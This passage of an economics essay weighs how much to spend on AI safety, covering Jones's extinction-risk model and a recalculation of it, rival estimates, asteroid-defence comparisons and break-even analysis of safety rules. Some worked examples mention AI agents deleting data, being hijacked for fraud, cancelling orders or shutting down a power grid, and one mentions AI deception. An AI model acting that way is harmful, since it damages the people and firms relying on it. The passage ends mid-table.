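A rule of thumb from information security sets an upper limit on the budget. Gordon and Loeb found in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss, and often far less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this result to AI agents. For a $100 billion expected cost, the limit would be $37 billion, though the right budget in the example is $2 billion. The rule fails for all-or-nothing measures. If a $50 billion repair would remove the whole $100 billion, and half a repair would remove nothing, the full repair is worth buying even though it exceeds the limit.

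### Jones's model

The argument that removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person comes from *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* by the Stanford economist Jones (2025). Jones begins by comparing AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, since the pandemic was fairly short and few people think 4 percent was the ideal amount.

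GDP per person is about $85,000 a year. Spread over 10 to 20 years, the $100,000 would justify spending roughly 5 to 10 percent of GDP a year, but only if the money removed the whole risk. Jones therefore models spending that removes only part of the risk.

A typical American divides income between consumption, *c*, and reducing the risk of extinction, *x*. After about ten years, the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

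u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, δ(x) is the risk that remains after spending *x*, V is the value of the life that follows, and β discounts that value because it comes later. Spending should rise until the last dollar reduces satisfaction now by as much as it raises the expected discounted value of future life, which happens when u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

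The budget depends heavily on how quickly the risk falls:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

In this formula, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. If the risk is 1 percent and spending can remove half of it, no budget can bring it below 0.5 percent. Each equal increase in spending removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk, so if one sum halves it, a second equal sum halves it again.

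Nobody knows the right values, so Jones chooses a baseline and then runs 10 million simulations with values drawn evenly from a range:

| Assumption | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1 percent | 0 to 2 percent |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50 percent | 0 to 100 percent |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 50 percent | 0 to 99 percent |
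| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline values, the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Halving the risk lowers it to 8.3 percent, and giving modest weight to future generations raises it to 29.5 percent. The best budget averages 8.1 percent across the simulations. About 65 percent of the runs justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, and 33 percent justify no spending, mostly because in those runs the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. The published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, still concludes that spending at least 1 percent can be justified in most of the cases considered.

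The model covers only extinction and does not add up the costs of different incidents, so a government could not use it to decide how much to spend on preventing chatbot errors or outages. It also leaves out any savings from everyday incidents that the same safety measures would prevent.

### Checking the 15.8 percent

The baseline budget is too high under the model's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but removing the entire 1 percent risk would be worth only $100,000 per person.

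The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the January 2025 version. Jones's formula for effectiveness measures spending as a share of ten years' GDP, while the value of life is a multiple of one year's consumption. This makes safety look about ten times cheaper than it is. Jones's slides from August 2025 give the same simulation results. In their baseline, spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth $25,000 a person, but it costs $85,000 a person.

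Anyone can redo the calculation. Jones lowers the value of life by a quarter, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left would have only 30 left when the risk arrives, and then discounts it by 1 percent a year. That gives a value of about 122 years' consumption, and solving the equation with it reproduces the 15.8 percent. Dividing the 122 by ten puts both sides in the same units. The table varies the effectiveness and keeps the other baseline values, except for the higher risk in the last column:

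| Removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Jones's equation, 1 percent risk | Matched units, 1 percent risk | Matched units, 5 percent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 percent | 7.2 percent of GDP | 0 | 0 |
| 50 percent | 15.8 percent | 0 | 8.3 percent |
| 90 percent | 10.5 percent | 1.4 percent | 7.8 percent |

With matched units and a 1 percent risk, the baseline budget is zero, because even the first dollars, which remove the most risk, return only about 42 cents each. No level of effectiveness would justify spending more than about 2 percent of GDP a year. By a rough recalculation, spending anything would be worthwhile in about one simulation run in six, instead of two in three.

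A large budget can still make sense if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. At 5 percent, the best budget with matched units is 8.3 percent of GDP, and at 10 percent it is 15.8 percent again. So the case for a large budget requires either a risk several times the 1 percent baseline or spending that works much better than Jones assumes.

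The table also shows that more effective safety measures don't always justify bigger budgets. If spending a year's GDP would remove 90 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, the best budget at a 5 percent risk falls slightly, because removing most of that removable risk takes less money.

Jones also suggests a smaller budget of $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of US GDP, and calls it straightforward to justify. Over ten years it would cost $1 trillion. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, that spending would pay for itself by cutting the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. At the baseline effectiveness, however, it would cut the risk by only about 0.012 points. To break even, the spending would have to be about two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes, or the risk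 would have to be about two and a half times as high.

### Two other routes to a large budget

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much people would give up to remove the risk entirely. In one of their main cases, AI makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year but has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone at the start. They calculate that people should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to remove that risk. With a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance of extinction 50 years later, the figure is still at least 10 percent a year.

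Giving up 87.5 percent of consumption would be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds if consumption then grew by 30 percent a year, because the remaining eighth would reach today's level in about eight years. Growiec and Prettner assume fairly low risk aversion for these figures, and say that more cautious people would give up almost everything.

Growiec and Prettner calculate the value of complete safety, but their calculation can't set a budget because it has no formula linking spending to risk. A patient might pay $100,000 for a certain cure and still be right to refuse a $1,000 treatment that doesn't work. Growiec and Prettner point out that spending on AI safety is close to zero percent of GDP and call the underinvestment "colossal", but that follows only if more spending would reduce the risk enough.

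Shulman and Thornley estimate that a package of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They calculate that reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth at least $646 billion, so the package would still break even if it reduced the risk by only 0.062 points.

They support the 0.1 points with a thought experiment about a large number of possible worlds, which differ in everything we are uncertain about, in proportion to the evidence. They think the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, and that 5 in 1,000 is a better estimate. The thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture, but the claim is still a judgement.

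The evidence is better for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the package's pandemic measures cost. Those measures can pass a cost-benefit test without an estimate of the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

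AI has no comparable record, and it is a small part of the package. Shulman and Thornley list costs of about $320 billion, mostly for preventing pandemics, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their most cautious values, the benefits of the AI spending would match its cost if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. If it can cut the risk by that much, their calculation supports an AI budget of around $1 billion a year, a hundredth of the budget in Jones's slides.

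| | Harm it covers | How it values the harm | Effect of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Extinction caused by AI | $10 million a life | Assumed formula |
| Growiec and Prettner | Extinction caused by AI | Lost satisfaction from future consumption | Complete removal of the risk |
| Shulman and Thornley | Any of three disasters that kills at least 5 billion people | $7 million a life | Assumed cut of 0.1 points |

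All three results rely on experts' opinions about how likely the disaster is. Jones's result and Shulman and Thornley's also use the value of a statistical life, which works best for small risks. Neither depends on counting future generations, so caring only about people alive today is no reason to dismiss them. Growiec and Prettner's figures do count future generations, because they add up humanity's welfare over an unlimited future. The weakest assumption in all three is about what the money would achieve.

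### What if the money does little, or makes things worse?

Jones handles uncertainty about effectiveness by trying a wide range of values. That is better than relying on one guess, but the range is another assumption. Drawing values evenly between 0 and 99 percent means that, on average, spending a year's GDP removes about half of the removable risk. If the range were 0 to 20 percent, most of the large budgets would disappear. The range also never goes below zero, so it excludes the possibility that spending increases the risk.

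Safety spending can increase risk. A programme might pay for research that makes AI more capable, or give companies false confidence in a dangerous system. Suppose a programme has a 60 percent chance of cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, and a 40 percent chance of raising it to 1.1 percent. On average it cuts the risk by 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of the 0.1-point cut its supporters would expect if they ignored the chance of harm.

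Very large budgets are also far outside anyone's experience. The grant-maker Longview directed just over $60 million in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. A budget of $100 billion a year would be more than 1,000 times as large, so results from small grants may not show what it would achieve. For example, there might not be enough trained researchers to hire. A government could expand spending in stages and measure the results of each, though the effect on everyday incidents is much easier to measure than the effect on the risk of extinction.

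Safety spending is also hard to separate from decisions about AI development. Lashkari notes in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how AI develops. If a rule requires months of testing before release, the cost includes both the testers' salaries and whatever people lose by waiting. Lashkari puts all US investment in AI at about 1 percent of GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP on safety would cost about 16 times that amount, so stopping the investment could be cheaper.

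Lashkari thinks economists should work on the problem despite the lack of data. That is reasonable, since a government has to choose a safety budget even if it refuses to guess how effective the spending would be, and choosing zero means assuming that the money would achieve almost nothing.

### What asteroid spending suggests

Governments spend much less on asteroid defence than this kind of reasoning would justify, as Chevalier shows in *Existential AI risk* (2025), a comment on Jones. An asteroid, like an AI disaster, could kill everyone, and one country's spending to prevent either protects all the others.

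The United States has spent roughly $3 billion on planetary defence, by a generous estimate, including a successful 2022 test of changing an asteroid's path. Chevalier guesses that this work halved the risk. If so, it would have cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000, preventing about 4,100 expected deaths. That is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a risk ten years away.

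The gap may be a little smaller than that, because about two-fifths of the risk in the calculation comes from asteroids that would destroy a city, not the whole country. If we count only asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation, and assume they would kill every American, the figure is about $1.2 million a life, still far below $7.5 million.

One explanation is that people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Another is that they find tiny probabilities hard to judge. But low spending doesn't prove that the public wants spending to be low. In a 2023 survey, 60 percent of Americans thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9 percent thought NASA shouldn't do it.

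Chevalier also suspects that countries leave the cost to others. In Shulman and Thornley's figures, a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would cost the United States more than the $646 billion it would gain, but a group of countries could split the cost and each gain more than it paid. The problem could be worse with AI, because a country that ignores an agreement to be careful might also gain a commercial lead.

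The asteroid figures are good evidence that governments won't adopt Jones's budgets without a change in politics. They are weaker evidence that the budgets are wrong, because governments can underspend on a danger for decades.

### The cost of delay

Slowing AI development might reduce the risk without a large budget, but it would also delay any benefits. In earlier work that Jones summarises in the slides, even very cautious people would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction if AI otherwise brought rapid growth and halved death rates.

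About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI would halve that number, delaying it by a year would lead to 1.5 million deaths. Extinction would kill all 340 million Americans, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.44 percentage points. Counting years of life instead of deaths would lower that threshold, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old. If AI did much less for medicine, the threshold would be lower still.

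Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a lab that must divide its computing power, or compute, between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. At full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, and the lab reaches AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months. More compute for safety can come from either of the other uses:

- If it comes from customers, they get less service now, but better models still arrive on time.
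- If it comes from capability research, better models arrive later. Customers also wait longer for the compute that the lab will free when the research is finished.

Gan finds that taking compute from customers is cheaper than slowing the research if customers could use the freed compute as soon as the research ends, and more expensive if they couldn't. Slowing the research also gives safety researchers more time, but it keeps each dangerous model in use for longer.

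In one of Gan's scenarios, customers give up services worth about two months of use, and the lab spends more of the extra safety compute early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the risk starts lower. Gan built these scenarios from judgements about the risk and doesn't present them as estimates, so they can't supply the missing evidence on effectiveness. They do show that what must be given up for safety depends on where the resources come from, which a budget in dollars can hide.

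### Private and social budgets

A company and a government would choose different safety budgets even if they agreed on the risk and on what would reduce it. One reason, as in the payment-system example, is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an AI developer's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 trillion loss. The expected cost to society is $2 billion a year. If the developer can pay at most $500 billion before it goes bankrupt, its expected cost is only $0.5 billion a year.

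Suppose a $600 million-a-year measure would halve the chance of an incident. It would reduce expected costs by $1 billion a year for society but only $250 million for the developer, so the developer wouldn't buy it. A government could require the measure or pay at least $350 million of its annual price. Threatening a larger fine wouldn't help, because the developer would already lose everything it has if the incident happened. Compulsory insurance, as Trout proposes, could close some of the gap between the developer's losses and society's, but only up to the policy's limit.

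In everyday incidents, a firm can instead lose more than society does. The furniture retailer whose AI agent cancelled orders did, because some of its customers bought from competitors. A firm in that position may spend more on safety than society would gain from it.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a similar pattern in a mathematical model of the market for AI. One company provides a language model, and several competing firms, such as travel agencies, use it in their products. Events happen in four steps:

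1. The provider decides how much to invest in making the model safer.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the price of access.
3. Each firm decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own use.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost firms money. More safety training makes accidents rarer, but each extra batch of training data helps less than the one before.

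The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. A safer chatbot lowers a travel agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals, and the agency ignores the rivals' losses when it decides how much to invest. The provider may invest too little, because it receives only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms. Suppose $6 million of safety training would save five travel agencies $2 million each. If the provider can collect only 40 percent of the $10 million saving through higher prices, it gets $4 million and won't do the training.

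Tsoy's results apply only to fairly small errors, because the model leaves out catastrophic risks. The model's main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. If a chatbot's bad advice costs travellers money they never recover, even the competing firms could be investing too little for society.

Regulation can change these choices. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total investment, and a strict one raises it. But it also cuts profits, and a standard that is too strict could make firms stop using the model or drive the provider out of the market. Fines for accidents also raise investment, at a similar cost to profits. Subsidies avoid that cost but need public money, and their effect depends on who receives them. While the firms are still paying for their own safety training, a subsidy to the provider leads them to cut back by as much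 as the provider adds, so the models they use are no safer. A subsidy to the firms would make those models safer.

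## Judging safety measures case by case

A regulator choosing between a safety standard and a subsidy doesn't need to know what all AI incidents cost. It needs to know which incidents each option would change, and by how much. It can find out in five steps:

1. Name the measure, its price and what people would do without it.
2. List the kinds of incident it would make rarer or less harmful.
3. Estimate the avoided cost for each kind that has usable data.
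4. Add up those avoided costs and nothing else.
5. If they come to less than the price, work out how likely or costly the remaining incidents on the list would have to be to make up the difference.

Suppose a government is considering a rule that a person must approve any action by an AI agent that deletes data, makes a large payment or switches off equipment. Complying would cost firms $60 million of staff time a year. Three of the affected kinds of incident have usable data:

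| Incident | Expected cost without the rule | Share the rule prevents | Avoided cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | $50 million | 40 percent | $20 million |
| Mistaken payments | $30 million | 50 percent | $15 million |
| Fraud through hijacked agents | $40 million | 25 percent | $10 million |
| Total | | | $45 million |

The rule is $15 million short of paying for itself. It would also affect a fourth kind of incident, in which an agent shuts down a region's power supply. A shutdown would cost $5 billion, but nobody knows how likely one is. If human approval would stop one in five shutdowns, the rule pays for itself when the yearly chance of a shutdown is above 1.5 percent. Without the savings on everyday incidents, the chance would have to be above 6 percent.

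The government still has to add up the estimates for four kinds of incident, because the rule affects all of them. But it can ignore copyright claims, faked videos and biological attacks, which the rule wouldn't change, so errors in those estimates can't affect this decision.

The first step matters because some firms may already do what the rule requires. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, one in five firms said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Suppose those firms already require human approval and account for a fifth of the losses in the table. The rule then saves $36 million instead of $45 million. If the other firms would pay the $60 million, the shortfall grows to $24 million, and the break-even chance of a shutdown rises to 2.4 percent.

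Analysts can also easily overestimate the share of incidents that a measure prevents. Anterola and colleagues model a cyberattack as a series of phases that must all succeed, so halving the chance of success in any one phase halves the chance of the whole attack. But attackers may have more than one way through a phase. Suppose they have a 50 percent chance of getting into a network by phishing and a 40 percent chance of getting in through a software flaw. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 70 percent. Staff training that halves the chance of successful phishing lowers this only to 55 percent, so it prevents about a fifth of break-ins rather than half.

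### How to find the break-even point

On average, a measure saves the yearly chance of an incident, multiplied by the cost of the incident and the share of that cost the measure prevents. It breaks even when this equals its price:

break-even chance = price ÷ (share of loss prevented × severity)

In the example of incidents A and B, a $15 million measure that prevents half the expected loss from a $10 billion payment-system failure breaks even if the chance of a failure without it is 0.3 percent ($15 million divided by $5 billion). The share of the loss prevented includes reductions in both the chance of a failure and the damage it causes. If the measure halved both, it would prevent 75 percent of the expected loss, and the break-even chance would fall to 0.2 percent.

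Officials who are fairly sure of the chance of an incident can instead work out what share of the loss a measure would have to prevent to justify its cost. If they put the chance of the payment-system failure at 1 in 1,000, its expected cost is $10 million a year. A $15 million measure would have to prevent 150 percent of the loss, which is impossible, so they can reject it without studying how well it works.

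The measure with the lowest break-even chance isn't always the best choice. Suppose one measure costs $1 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of the loss from a disaster, while another costs $15 million a year and would prevent $5 billion. The first breaks even if the disaster has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, and the second breaks even at 0.3 percent. If the true chance is 1 percent, the first has an expected net gain of $9 million a year and the second $35 million.

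### Prevention, mitigation and response

Jackson and Frelinger's 2025 RAND report, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, applies this reasoning to AI. Its subtitle mentions AI-caused industrial accidents, "9/11s" and extinction events. The report's scenarios are based on past disasters, and Jackson later wrote that even the costliest would fall well below a national or global catastrophe.

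RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*, an overview of its research on terrorism and disasters, describes a report that explores what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. Past disasters can help answer only part of that question, because they suggest how much an AI incident might cost but not how often one will happen.

The conditions differ for the three approaches. Suppose an AI failure that halts a country's ports would cost $2 billion and has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. The government could buy any of these:

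| Measure | Yearly price | What it does | Average yearly saving | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention: test port software before each update | $30 million | Cuts the chance by 40 percent | $40 million | 3.75 percent |
| Mitigation: keep staff who can run the ports by hand | $20 million | Cuts the damage by a quarter | $25 million | 4 percent |
| Response: keep a repair team on standby | $5 million, plus $50 million when used | Cuts the damage by a tenth | $7.5 million | 3.3 percent |

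Prevention works only if the testers can recognise the fault before it causes a failure. Mitigation doesn't require anyone to know the cause, and staff who can run a port by hand are also useful after a storm or an attack by human hackers. If they save another $10 million a year in those emergencies, mitigation breaks even at a 2 percent chance of an AI failure. A repair team can help only if the failure unfolds slowly enough for it to act, and it would be useless in a disaster that left nobody to do the repairs.

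Each measure is worth its cost on its own, but the government shouldn't buy all three. Testing cuts the chance of a failure from 5 percent to 3 percent, which is below the break-even point for the other two. The analyst therefore has to recalculate the baseline chance of failure after each purchase.

Response measures can also cause losses when people use them by mistake. Jackson and Michael Vermeer have studied switches that would cut off a local area's internet during a damaging AI incident. If each cut-off costs a city $20 million and operators raise four false alarms for every real incident, the cut-offs cost $100 million per real incident. The switch is worth having only if it prevents enough damage to cover both this cost and the cost of installing it.

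### A $10 billion research programme

Research is harder to judge because it might make many kinds of incident rarer, or none. A second RAND study, from March 2026, examines a major national investment in research on making AI trustworthy. According to Society Speaks' online discussion of it, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), the study uses break-even analysis to see whether the investment could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

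Suppose such a programme costs $10 billion. How much harm would there have to be without it? The answer depends on the share of losses it prevents:

| Share of losses prevented | Losses needed to break even | Number of $5 billion incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $1 trillion | 200 |
| 5 percent | $200 billion | 40 |
| 10 percent | $100 billion | 20 |
| 25 percent | $40 billion | 8 |

The CrowdStrike outage cost large US companies about $5 billion, Parametrix estimated. A programme that prevented a tenth of losses from AI incidents would pay for itself if AI would otherwise cause about 20 outages of that size while the research was in use. Officials may find a number of outages easier to judge than a probability.

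The timing of the incidents also matters. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells US agencies to discount future benefits at both 3 percent and 7 percent a year. If all the incidents came ten years after the spending, the programme would need about 27 of them at 3 percent and about 39 at 7 percent.

The programme could also lead firms to adopt AI sooner by making it more trustworthy. If the extra output was worth $6 billion, avoided incidents would have to cover only the other $4 billion. At a 10 percent share, that would take eight incidents instead of 20.

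The share is the hardest number to defend. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US experts to judge 11 categories of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes, in three rounds in early 2025. The experts were not very optimistic about the measures' feasibility.

The calculation should include doubts like these. If a research programme has a 30 percent chance of producing something firms can use, and would prevent 10 percent of losses if it did, it prevents 3 percent on average. It would break even if losses were about $333 billion, or 67 incidents.

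### How governments use break-even analysis

US agencies already have instructions to work this way when they can't put a price on something important. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, now in force, they should ask how small a rule's unpriced benefits could be before its costs outweighed its benefits, and say which unpriced effects matter most and why.

The method suits counter-terrorism rules because officials can estimate the damage from an attack much better than its probability. The US Transportation Security Administration, for example, included a break-even analysis in its 2016 rule on airport body scanners.

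Suppose a screening rule costs $200 million a year and a bombed airliner would cost $4 billion. The rule pays for itself if it prevents one bombing every 20 years. If it catches only half of the bombers who would otherwise succeed, there must be at least one such bomber every ten years for the rule to break even. If half of those it stops then attack a train instead, with the same damage, there must be at least one every five years.

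The last adjustment applies to AI too. If a developer blocks criminals from using its model, they may just switch to another company's. The avoided cost is then only the extra damage they would have done with the first model, which could be close to zero.

A second weakness is that officials can make almost any rule look reasonable by assuming a large enough attack. If the bombing in the example cost $40 billion instead of $4 billion, the rule would need to prevent only one every 200 years to justify its cost. Agencies can guard against this by publishing the result for several sizes of attack, as the earlier table for the power grid does.

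A California example is closer to AI. In 2024 the state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, assessed proposed rules on cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and automated decisions, such as software that screens job applicants. It estimated that the rules would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in direct costs in the first year, though it later narrowed them, which lowered the cost. It put a dollar value on the cybercrime losses the rules would prevent, but described other benefits in words, including greater privacy and protection from unfair automated decisions.

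Break-even analysis can help weigh benefits that are described only in words. California has about 39 million residents, so $3.5 billion is about $90 per resident. Someone who thought the extra privacy and fairness were worth more than that in that year could support the original proposal even if it prevented no cybercrime.

But the package combined rules that affect different harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that security audits cost $2 billion and prevent $5 billion of cybercrime, while the rules on automated decisions cost $1 billion and prevent no cybercrime. Together they cost $3 billion and save $5 billion, so the package passes. But the savings come entirely from the audits, so they give no reason to adopt the other rules. If those rules would prevent 100,000 unfair decisions, preventing each one must be worth at least $10,000 to justify the cost. California might well decide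 that it is, but it should judge those rules separately from the audits.

### What counts as a catastrophe in law

Some AI laws define catastrophic risk by the size of a single incident instead of a yearly expected cost. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define it as a risk that could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues report that these laws require companies to mitigate such risks.

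The two halves of the definition are roughly consistent for deaths but not for injuries. At the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per life, 51 deaths come to about $724 million. If preventing a serious injury is worth a tenth as much as preventing a death, 51 serious injuries come to only about $72 million, but they meet the same threshold.

Other very costly incidents may not cross SB 53's $1 billion threshold, which refers to property damage. Much of the loss from the CrowdStrike outage was business that companies missed while their computers were down, so an AI outage of the same size might not count.

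A threshold like this can't show whether a particular safety measure is worth its price. A $15 million measure that halves the chance of a $1 billion incident breaks even if that chance is 3 percent a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the incident still meets the law's definition of a catastrophe, but the measure saves only $50,000 a year on average. A measure against thousands of small frauds could save far more without affecting any incident near the threshold.

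Legislators still have good reason to use thresholds. A court can establish that an incident killed 60 people much more easily than it can establish a yearly expected cost. A threshold also directs attention to the incidents a developer is most likely to be unable to pay for. It works as a rule for which risks a company must examine, but choosing safety measures requires a separate calculation.

AI companies' own thresholds are even harder to compare with a price. Anterola and colleagues examined the cyber thresholds in force in mid-2026. Google DeepMind's depended on how much extra harm a model could be expected to cause, while OpenAI's depended on what the model could do, such as carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold. So the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. To estimate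 an avoided cost from a capability, an analyst would still need to know how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do.

### Research, unknown disasters and fixed budgets

The case-by-case method is hard to apply to general research. For instance, a better way to detect deception by AI systems might prevent fraud, sabotage and disasters that nobody has listed. As the list of affected incidents grows, the sum of their expected costs gets closer to the aggregate figure that the method was meant to avoid estimating.

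Often the analyst doesn't need to estimate the cost of every kind of incident. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million a year, and the three best-measured kinds of incident it affects have a combined expected cost of $5 billion a year. The programme pays for itself if it prevents 2 percent of those losses, whatever else it does. If 2 percent looks easy to achieve, the analyst can leave out the other kinds of incident. If it looks too high, adding a fourth kind with an expected cost of $5 billion a year lowers the required reduction to 1 percent, but the answer then depends on how good the fourth estimate is.

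Whether research can prevent even 1 percent is hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* describes how hard it is to say what public research spending produces, for whom, how soon and compared with what alternative. Economists have been estimating the returns to research since the 1950s, and health economists have traced money from the US National Institutes of Health through new drugs to lower death rates. A similar study for AI might follow a grant to a new monitoring technique, then count how many fewer databases agents deleted at the firms that adopted it. But the firms might be using very different models by the time the results arrived.

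If every dollar has to be justified by a particular incident, no money goes to protecting against disasters that nobody has listed. An aggregate figure doesn't solve this, because it also leaves out disasters nobody has thought of. Officials can favour measures that work even when the cause is unknown, such as backups and manual controls, and use protection from unlisted disasters to decide between measures that are otherwise close. They could also set aside part of the budget for such measures, though they would have to judge how large that reserve should be rather than calculate it.

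A fixed budget requires a common scale, since officials have to compare the measures that pass. But they only have to compare the measures' savings. Suppose a government has $100 million and three options that affect unrelated incidents:

| Measure | Price | Avoided cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of hospital AI | $60 million | $150 million | $90 million |
| Fraud detection | $50 million | $110 million | $60 million |
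| Backup systems for ports | $50 million | $105 million | $55 million |

Hospital testing has the largest net gain and saves the most per dollar, but it leaves too little money for either of the others. Fraud detection and port backups together cost exactly $100 million and gain $115 million, so the government should buy those two. With $160 million, it should buy all three. It can make these choices without estimating the total cost of AI incidents.

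The method can also suggest how large the budget should be. Jones set a budget from the value of reducing one very large risk. A government working case by case would instead list the measures that pass, starting with the best, and add up their prices. This budget can't exceed the total price of the measures people have designed, so it could be too small if few people are working on new ones.

### Judging the odds

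Break-even analysis still requires a judgment about probability, but only about whether it exceeds a threshold. If a measure pays for itself when the yearly chance of an incident is 0.3 percent, someone has to decide whether the true chance is higher.

Forecasts can help in judging a safety measure when they all fall on the same side of the threshold for adopting it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of whether AI will cause a major harm event before the end of 2050. An event could qualify by causing $100 billion in damage or by harming a very large number of people. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 70 percent, while the public gave 35 percent.

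Spread evenly over 25 years, those chances are about 3.8, 4.7 and 1.7 percent a year. Suppose a measure costs $100 million a year and works equally well against every event of this kind, and each event costs $100 billion. It has to prevent this share of the expected loss:

| Whose forecast | Yearly chance | Share the measure must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 1.7 percent | 5.9 percent |
| Experts | 3.8 percent | 2.6 percent |
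| Superforecasters | 4.7 percent | 2.1 percent |

If the measure prevents 10 percent of the loss, all three groups should support it, even though their forecasts differ by almost a factor of three. If it prevents 4 percent, it is worth funding under the other two groups' forecasts but not under the public's.

Few real measures would work against every kind of event. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. If those two causes make up half of the risk, a measure that affects only them has to prevent twice the share in the table. The forecasts also give no yearly pattern that officials could budget around. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would come by 2035.

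Even people who agree on the odds can make different choices. Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst, gives the example of a homeowner deciding whether to strengthen a house against earthquakes. The decision depends on how often earthquakes happen, how severe they are and what the work costs, but also on the owner's wealth and attitude to risk. Suppose the work costs $1,500 a year and would prevent a $500,000 loss that has a 1-in-400 chance of happening each year. On average it saves only $1,250 a year, but an owner with no other savings might still want it because losing the house would ruin them.

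A small firm that one AI failure could bankrupt has reason to pay more for a safety measure than the measure would save on average. A government has less reason to do so because it can spread most losses across millions of taxpayers, unless a loss is so large that it makes the whole country poorer.

### When disasters have to be judged together

Judging measures one at a time has a deeper problem when losses are that large. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show that a society can be wrong to prevent all of the disasters it faces, even if each would be worth preventing on its own.

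Preventing one disaster makes it less worthwhile to prevent a second, for two reasons. Paying to prevent the first leaves people with less to spend, so paying to prevent the second hurts more. And once the first is no longer a threat, people can expect to be richer in future, so the losses from the second matter less to them.

A simple version of their model again assumes that an extra dollar becomes worth four times as much to people when their consumption halves. With three similar disasters, people would permanently give up 50 percent of their consumption to remove any one of them, and removing each one costs 40 percent of whatever consumption is left. Each measure therefore passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

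In the model, the benefits of removing disasters add up on a scale of wellbeing, while the costs multiply. Giving up a share *w* of consumption multiplies hardship on this scale by 1 ÷ (1 − *w*), so giving up half doubles it. Removing one disaster is worth that 100 percent increase in hardship. Removing two is worth a 200 percent increase, or a tripling, which corresponds to giving up 67 percent of consumption. Removing the first disaster costs 40 percent of consumption, and removing the second costs 40 percent of the remaining 60, for a total of 64 percent.

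| Disasters removed | Most that people would give up | What it costs | Overall effect, compared with removing none |
|---|---|---|---|
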